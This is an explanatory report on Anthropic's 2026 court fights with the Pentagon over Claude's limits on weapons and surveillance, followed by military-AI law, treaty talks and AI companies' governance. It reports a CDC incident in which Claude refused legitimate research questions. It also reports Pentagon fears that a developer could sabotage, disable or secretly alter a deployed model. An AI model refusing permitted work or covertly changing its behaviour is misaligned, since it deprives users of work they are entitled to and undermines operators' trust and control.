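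The companies mostly explain this by citing foreign rivals and national defence needs, while critics point to money. The prototype contracts can't have been much of a temptation, since $200 million at most is small next to what the developers earn elsewhere. But the Pentagon's budget is nearly $1 trillion, so a developer might reasonably hope for much larger contracts later. It might also worry about losing other customers, since the Pentagon, in its order against Anthropic, also told defence contractors to stop using the company's products.

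## What happens when a government rejects a developer's limits?

Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US military could use its Claude models. In early 2026 the government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor. A judge in California ruled in August that this was unlawful punishment for criticising the government. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a narrower measure, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

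### The two limits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon later got Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser rules than the commercial one. By January 2026, those rules allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

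Anthropic could enforce these two limits only through its contract. It supplied the models but couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use. The Pentagon seemed comfortable with the arrangement. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and one of its AI prototype contracts in July 2025.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds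 of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

A better model could one day remove the objection to weapons, but the objection to surveillance would remain because even a model that works perfectly can be used to exploit a gap in the law. This made it hard for Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "any lawful use". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include that term in every contract for AI services.

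### The deadline and the ban

Amodei and Michael traded draft contract language by email from December to early March, and Lin found their exchanges consistently respectful. The two sides were blunter in public. Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies in a January essay. Hegseth said the Pentagon wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

They met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

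Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government put defence orders ahead of a company's other business. He would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how he could have meant both threats, since together they treated Claude as both essential and too dangerous to use.

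Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. But the Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic didn't help with the phase-out.

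A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all supply the military and run the data centres that deliver Claude to customers. Anthropic would have struggled to survive without these companies, although it could survive without the Pentagon's business.

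Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. US officials had previously reserved this label for foreign adversaries, according to a briefing for contractors on Mondaq. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and told them to write the ban into their contracts with defence companies.

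The personnel office had already blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury and the State Department had soon followed. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them. The company estimated that it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. That loss would have been serious but probably not fatal, since the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year.

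### Two supply chain laws

Hegseth used two laws on the same day, which is why two courts heard the dispute. One is section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which came out of a 2010 debate in Congress about attacks on military computer systems through imported technology. It covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine the system. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier only from certain sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence or the command of troops. He must first decide in writing that less intrusive measures would not work, and tell Congress which ones he considered.

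The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets agencies exclude a company both as a direct supplier and as a subcontractor. A company notified of its exclusion has 60 days to petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic filed that petition on 9 March and sued over section 3252 in California the same day.

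### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered.

The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo by Michael. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector gave evidence that Anthropic can't reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon installs it, and the government didn't rebut this. To change the model, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using.

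By the summer the government had changed its argument, and its lawyers were saying that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude. Lin answered that many defence software suppliers could do the same with an update. In her view, Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and argued in public. She read section 3252 as a law against hidden sabotage, and a company that openly insists on a contract term isn't hiding anything.

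The procedure was poor too. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures weren't available, but he didn't discuss any in his decision or his letters to Congress. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had said nothing in public. The government's lawyers claimed that a quiet refusal would have created the same risk.

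Lin didn't believe the government's security claims, and the best evidence against them was the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written that the risk grew when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a security concern.

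Another of Lin's points is weaker. The government's lawyers said Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract's terms. Lin took this as an admission that signing on 27 February wouldn't have spared Anthropic punishment. But three days earlier, Hegseth had offered to spare the company if it signed.

Michael's behaviour after the designation is also awkward for the government. On the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He is very unlikely to have believed he was about to sign a deal with a saboteur. The government argued that it wouldn't have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought it had wanted to punish speech publicly while making a deal privately. The email is also consistent with the Pentagon simply using the designation to get a better deal.

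Lin held that due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before penalising it. Anthropic could then have corrected Michael's mistake about how Claude works, for example. There was no emergency that excused the government from taking these steps.

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, finding that the company hadn't shown that Trump had no power at all to order agencies to stop using its products. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

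### Why the Washington court ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit leaned the other way from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

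On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, in an opinion by Katsas that the law firm Steptoe summarised in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority held that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable and that, because national security was at stake, judges should resolve doubts about the law in the government's favour. The majority didn't dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. But it read FASCSA as covering a product that might fail the military for any reason, whatever its maker's motive.

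Two pieces of evidence persuaded them. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon said people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

Lin had looked at what appear to be the same two incidents and found little of significance in either. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which in 2025 was using the commercial Claude instead of the government version. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested the CDC was unhappy with the result. In the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software supplier. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to it.

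The appeals court's worry about refusals is still more plausible than Michael's worry about sabotage. Anthropic can't switch off a model that the Pentagon has installed, but the model can refuse a request by itself. The Pentagon can test for such refusals, though no test will cover everything that might come up in a war. The CDC incident shows that Claude sometimes refuses legitimate work. It is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which the Pentagon had used for a year. According to Anthropic's undisputed evidence, the company had received only praise for Claude Gov from government customers.

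Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she thought Hegseth had used FASCSA unlawfully because it requires the same malicious intent as section 3252. If she is right, the government loses under both laws, since nobody has shown malice. Under the majority's reading, the limits in section 3252 matter much less, because the Pentagon can get a similar result under FASCSA without proving a motive.

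The courts therefore agree more about the supply chain laws than their opposite results suggest, but they disagree about the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's speech was protected, but that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its speech. The court also found that Anthropic had received due process, because the Pentagon promptly told the company its reasons and then let it contest them.

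The timing somewhat supports the D.C. Circuit. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term. But by then Amodei had published his essay and given an interview to the *New York Times*. A dispute about a contract term also doesn't explain why Michael listed press statements among his reasons.

The courts also reviewed different government actions. Lin considered Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation together, and the first two went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems. The D.C. Circuit considered only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which looks much more like a customer's decision to stop buying.

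On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government filed its opposition on 18 November. Lin's ruling may not last either, since Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. An appeal against her March order was already on hold while the judges in San Francisco waited for the D.C. Circuit.

### The best case for each side

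The Pentagon can argue that it must know before an operation starts that its tools will work. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders offered at a December meeting to consider exceptions to their limits, but that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get one. A commander who has to call a supplier during an attack has a serious problem, even if the supplier always agrees. The Pentagon can also point out that nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, so it has to rely on the maker's good faith more than it would with a truck or a rifle.

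Disagreeing with a developer's limits is a good reason for a government to buy from another developer, but a much worse reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude. It is no reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order to contractors.

The government's conduct also undercuts its claim that it feared Anthropic. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model.

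Anthropic's best argument is that it was describing the limits of its own product. It knows from testing where Claude fails, and few people would want a manufacturer to certify a part for a use it considers unsafe. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the limits didn't leave the military without AI. The argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, where Anthropic was also making a political judgment that the law permits too much. Whether a company should have a say in that judgment is a separate question from whether the government may punish it for seeking one.

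Anthropic can also argue that its punishment affected far more than Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. At the July hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no.

### What a US developer can refuse

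A developer can refuse a contract that allows any lawful use, keep its limits, explain them in public and give up the government's business. Neither court ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without its two limits. But a developer can't make the Pentagon remain a customer, and the government has several ways to respond.

| Government response | Legal position after the two rulings |
|---|---|
| Buy from another developer | Lawful if it follows the normal purchasing rules |
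| Exclude the developer from the Pentagon's supply chain under FASCSA | Upheld, though Anthropic wants a rehearing |
| Designate the developer a supply chain risk under section 3252 | Unlawful in Anthropic's case, because nobody had grounds to suspect sabotage |
| Order every federal agency to stop using its products | Lin found this retaliatory, but didn't rule that a president could never do it |
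| Forbid military contractors to do any business with it | Unlawful, and the government no longer defends it |
| Compel supply under the Defense Production Act | Untested, because Hegseth only threatened it |

The two legal responses at the top of the table would be enough to remove most developers from military work. According to Michael, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work to Anthropic's rivals by the time the D.C. Circuit ruled. If Anthropic wins the rehearing, it would regain the right to compete for that work, but the Pentagon could still ask for the same contract term.

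The reach of the FASCSA exclusion is unclear. Steptoe points out that the Pentagon hasn't posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting database, which it must do before the exclusion can apply broadly. The Pentagon has also suggested that companies can't use Anthropic's products on certain systems even for work outside a government contract, which may go further than the law allows. A contractor that uses Claude to write its ordinary business software might therefore stop using it to be safe.

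Courts may not always get to examine the government's reasons. *Lawfare* describes a provision that appears to bar any federal court from reviewing the Pentagon's action if the Pentagon limits disclosure of its decision. In *Lawfare*'s view, Anthropic had several ways around the bar. The question hardly arose in California because the government filed its whole record in public, but a future defence secretary might limit disclosure.

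The Defense Production Act could matter most in the long run, because it is the only one of these responses that would force a developer to supply its model rather than lose a customer. The two limits on Claude Gov were terms in a contract, so an order that overrode them might not require Anthropic to change the model. If the Pentagon also wanted a model that refused fewer requests, Anthropic would have to train one. No court has decided whether the Act can force a company to build a new product it considers unsafe.

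## Do laws and treaties restrict military control of AI?

Laws and treaties put some limits on what armed forces may do with AI, but they don't stop them from controlling it. Europe's two main AI laws exempt military use. The law of armed conflict covers attacks that involve AI. The Pentagon also has a directive on autonomous weapons, but it can rewrite that directive. In November 2026 governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on such weapons. They instead agreed to work for two more years on a document that may not be binding.

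### The military exemptions

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and, for many others, puts duties on developers and users. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, exempts any AI system sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies.

The word "exclusively" matters because militaries use much of the same AI as civilians. Suppose a developer sells the same chatbot to hospitals and to a European army. Under the explanatory note in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the developer must make the chatbot comply with the Act because it has civilian users, but the army can use it for military purposes without following the Act. A separate version built only for the army would also be exempt. If the army then lent that version to the police, the police would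 have to make sure it complied.

The recital gives two legal reasons for the exemption. The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For defence, the recital also describes international law as a more suitable framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. That is a respectable legal argument, but no treaty has been written specifically for autonomous weapons.

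Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* reports that negotiators settled the exemption in the final stage of talks on the Act, and warns that national security is hard to separate from public security. For example, a government that used AI to watch a protest movement would escape the Act if it could call this national security, but not if the work counted as ordinary policing.

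The other law is a 2024 convention on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights body separate from the EU. The convention doesn't cover matters of "national defence". The European Commission (2025) attributes this to the Council's founding treaty, the Statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. The Council of Europe (2024) likewise explains that the convention covers only matters within the organisation's mandate. The Statute dates from 1949, so the exclusion doesn't reflect any judgment about military AI.

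The convention's exemption for national security was more of a choice. Governments don't have to apply the convention to AI that protects their national security interests, although the Commission says they must still respect international human rights law. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who doubts that anyone can effectively enforce a text with so many caveats.

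### What binds armed forces now

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that these duties also apply to autonomous weapons.

Autonomous weapons can make the duties harder to carry out. Suppose a commander launches a drone that will attack anything its sensors classify as an armoured vehicle. The commander may not know which vehicle it will hit, or when and where. Without knowing whether the vehicle will be in an empty field or outside a hospital, the commander cannot easily weigh the military gain against the likely harm to civilians. Confining the drone to a small area for a short time reduces the problem, but no general rule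 of law requires a human to approve each target.

The Pentagon adds further rules in Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, which OpenAI's contract cites, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon must test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most new kinds twice, before development and before the armed forces receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this senior review for urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

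The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. "Appropriate" judgment could mean deciding to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles.

This weakens the limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract, which depends partly on Pentagon policy. The Pentagon's directive requires human judgment somewhere in the process, but not necessarily just before each strike. OpenAI's clause might prohibit very little, depending on how the Pentagon interprets the directive.

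### The campaign for a treaty

An international rule has been most likely to come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has five protocols, each covering a kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

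In early September 2026, an expert group under the convention agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft. They removed a requirement that a human check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news site.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to move from discussion to a treaty. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Their proposal left any specific bans for the negotiators to work out. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028.

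On 29 October, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 countries voted for a resolution urging the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

The vote doesn't show that 163 countries want a binding treaty, because "instrument" can also mean a set of voluntary guidelines. Løvold counts 130 countries that have signalled support for a treaty. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a report that nearly 100 countries voiced support for binding talks around the Geneva conference. Even that lower figure would be a large majority of the convention's 128 members if all of those countries belonged to it.

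### What happened in Geneva

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the delegates to start negotiating binding rules, including clear prohibitions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty gave up one word after another. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but other reports agree on the result. By Thursday evening there were proposals to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday the delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term few of them seemed to understand. At about two in the morning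 on Saturday, they were considering a plan to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions, and both were gone by half past three.

The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. According to Anews, the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

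The new mandate is a small step forward because the experts now have to produce the instrument itself. Since 2023 they had been working on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so Russia and the United States can still veto the instrument's contents and legal force. The convention hasn't produced a new protocol since 2003.

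Russia seems to have been more obstructive than the United States in November. RBC-Ukraine, relaying the *Guardian*, reported that diplomats accused the Russian delegation of deliberately wasting time and said the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept. The United States still opposed a binding treaty. According to the same report, so did Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, while China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to. If the report is right, removing Russia's veto would not have produced a treaty that most of the leading military powers would join.

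Existing humanitarian law prohibits indiscriminate attacks, whatever launches them, so some delegates were partly right to argue that it is sufficient. But it leaves each army to decide how much human control a lawful attack needs. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to settle this in advance with a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restricts the rest.

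Løvold thinks governments serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a precedent, since its supporters negotiated it outside the convention after failing to get a ban within it. Neither Russia nor the United States joined, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia moved to leave. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could probably get many signatures quickly and might make the weapons less respectable, but it would not bind the countries best able to build them.

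### What Congress has done

American law matters more now that the Pentagon insists on contracts that allow any lawful use. If Congress made a use illegal, the Pentagon couldn't demand it under such a contract, and a developer could refuse it without risking its business.

Congress has mostly asked for information. The annual defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. It also declares that AI should not weaken the principle that humans must carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these provisions prohibits autonomous weapons.

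In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed an AI Guardrails Act to write limits like Anthropic's into law. Her bill would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Axios reported in the spring that Congress had stalled on military AI.

Surveillance may be the better subject for a law, because the gap in existing law is easier to identify. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, but the Senate didn't pass it. Such a law would restrict surveillance whether an agency used Claude, Grok or human analysts.

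### Limits on use leave control alone

Even the strictest of these proposals would leave armed forces with a great deal of control over advanced AI. An army that obeyed a ban on autonomous weapons could still commission a frontier model, own shares in its developer, decide how the model should behave and use it to plan a war. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the talks in Geneva, said the next two years should clarify which weapons countries can prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. That work does not cover ownership or development of the underlying AI.

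A ban on autonomous weapons would also be a poor substitute for a rule on AI. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI, while an AI system such as Maven can find targets and pass them to a human who gives the order to fire. Such a system isn't an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, even if the human accepts nearly every suggestion. The requirement that Russia and the United States removed from the September text would have covered some of these cases, because it dealt with how a human handles AI's suggestions.

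Limits on use, such as a ban on weapons that hunt people, could still save the lives of civilians near a battlefield, whoever owned the AI. But a treaty that banned only certain drones would do little to reassure someone who fears that a general could use advanced AI to seize power.

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

A government can check a limit on long-range missiles by looking for the silos, submarines or large vehicles they need. Satellites can photograph many of these, and inspectors can visit and count them.

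A limit on autonomy restricts what a weapon's software does. Two drones might look identical even if only one waits for an operator's approval before attacking. An inspector with access to the software might be able to tell them apart, but the army could install a different version after the inspection. Armies also have a good reason to refuse access, because seeing how a drone recognises tanks could help an enemy work out how to disguise them. If the drone relies on a trained model, reading the code may not reveal how it will behave in every situation.

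Watching how an army fights doesn't settle the matter either, because public information often doesn't show how much a human was involved in a particular attack, as Anews notes. The army that carried out the attack usually holds the best records, and it could alter them. Even accurate records can be misleading, because they might show that an operator approved every strike when the operator glanced at each target for only two seconds and hardly judged any of them.

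A drone with no radio link can't receive human approval after launch, so an inspector who found one designed to choose targets in flight would have good evidence that it was autonomous. But a radio link wouldn't show that a drone was under human control, because a drone with one can also attack on its own. Countries could instead limit the number or range of all armed drones, which would be easier to check but would also restrict drones under full human control.

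Compliance with a national law would be easier to check than compliance with a treaty. Congress can demand records from the Pentagon and send investigators with security clearances, whereas Russia would not let American officials search its targeting software at will. This makes a limit on domestic surveillance more practical than a worldwide limit on autonomous weapons, provided Congress uses its oversight powers.

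Countries sometimes accept treaties that they can't verify. The Biological Weapons Convention, one of Hibbard's models for a ban on intelligent weapons, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining it. The ban on chemical weapons, his other model, allows inspectors to visit factories and take samples. Autonomous weapons are more like biological weapons, because much of the relevant work has civilian uses and is easy to hide. Governments might still sign a ban for moral reasons or to discourage open use, but those that suspected a rival of cheating would have a strong motive to keep developing the weapons.

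## Can a company's legal structure keep investors from taking control?

None of the laws on military AI limits who may own a developer, so a company that wants to avoid investor control has to write the limits into its own structure. Good drafting can stop investors from voting themselves into control, but it gives much less protection when investors, executives and employees all want the same thing, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Its structure prevents outside shareholders from winning a general vote against a majority of its founders.

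### Selling shares without selling control

A hedge fund that dislikes a company's strategy can buy shares, persuade other shareholders to vote with it, and replace the board, which can then replace the management. AI developers have tried several ways to block this.

One way to keep investors from taking control is to put a nonprofit on top of the business. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can buy it. If it alone appoints the directors of the business, investors can own most of the business without choosing any of its directors. The nonprofit's own directors usually pick their successors, so this protection depends heavily on who they are.

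A company can also cap investors' returns. If the cap is 100 times the investment, someone who puts in $10 million can receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that goes to the nonprofit. An investor who has reached the cap gains nothing if the company takes more risks for profit. Until then, the investor wants growth as much as any other shareholder does, and a cap that high matters only if the company is spectacularly successful. The cap also doesn't reduce investors' voting power.

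Special voting shares give a small group, usually the founders, more votes than its stake would normally carry. According to figures cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that a company can deny investors votes and still raise money. It doesn't show that founder control raises returns, because founders of the most promising companies can probably demand the best terms.

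A developer that needs money and chips from a cloud company can sell it non-voting shares.

Finally, a trust can hold a share whose only power is to elect some of the directors. This resembles a nonprofit parent, but the trust needs no claim on the profits, and the trustees can be people who own no stock and so don't get richer when the share price rises.

### What founder control has withstood

Special voting shares have a good record of keeping founders in control. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through such shares, so activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings couldn't outvote him, and the company pushed back against them for years. The shareholders may well have been right. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

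Founders who seek this power late can end up in court. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's founders are being sued in Delaware for trying to add it seven years after the fact, and that a shareholder challenge to Meta's latest attempt to preserve Zuckerberg's control has just begun. Someone who buys shares in a company a founder already controls has much less to complain about.

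Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of Grok. He held most of SpaceX's votes while owning less than half of its shares, and The Straits Times describes the company's stock market listing as having concentrated power with him. Outside investors therefore own part of xAI but have little say over it. xAI registered as a public benefit corporation in 2023 but gave up that status the following year without announcing it, which shows that the status offers little protection when one person controls the votes.

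### OpenAI's nonprofit and its capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shares to sell. Its backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but it collected only a fraction of that, and training large models soon cost far more than donors were giving. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investment, with returns for the first investors capped at 100 times their money. Microsoft put in $1 billion that year. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for investors.

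On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the main investor, had no vote and no seat on the board. But it offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them held equity in the company, which investors valued at more than $80 billion. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff. Five days after his dismissal, Altman returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

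The nonprofit's legal powers worked as its founders had written them. Nobody outvoted the directors or went to court to overturn the dismissal. But the staff had a better offer from an investor that could supply both salaries and computers, and if they had accepted it, the directors would have been left in charge of a company with hardly any employees.

The episode is weaker evidence about investors than it appears, because the employees had their own reasons to oppose the board. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board never gave them a detailed explanation. The directors might have held out if they had explained themselves and found a successor the staff respected. Still, their opponents defeated them without needing any votes.

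### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Investors had a strong interest in the change. SoftBank, for example, had reserved the right to invest much less if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025.

This time, state attorneys general had the power to object. They supervise charities and can go to court if a nonprofit gives up assets it holds for a charitable purpose. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it registered, and California, where it operates. After talks with both, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

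The two attorneys general let the recapitalisation go ahead that October, on conditions:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the sole power to appoint and remove the business's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can order OpenAI to hold back a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe meetings of the business's board but can't be a member of it.
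- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice before it makes major changes to its governance.

The safety duty is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance interests. It is also easier to enforce, because an attorney general can act without owning shares.

OpenAI replaced its caps on profit with ordinary stock after six years, well before the caps could have reduced most investors' returns. Altman argued that the caps had suited a world with one dominant AI developer but not one with many.

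The nonprofit parent has lasted better than the cap. Its main weakness is that nearly the same people sat on both boards when the deal closed, so the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The attorneys general gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who don't also sit on the board of the business. This separation is modest, because two directors could ask difficult questions but couldn't outvote the rest.

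### DeepMind's bid for independence

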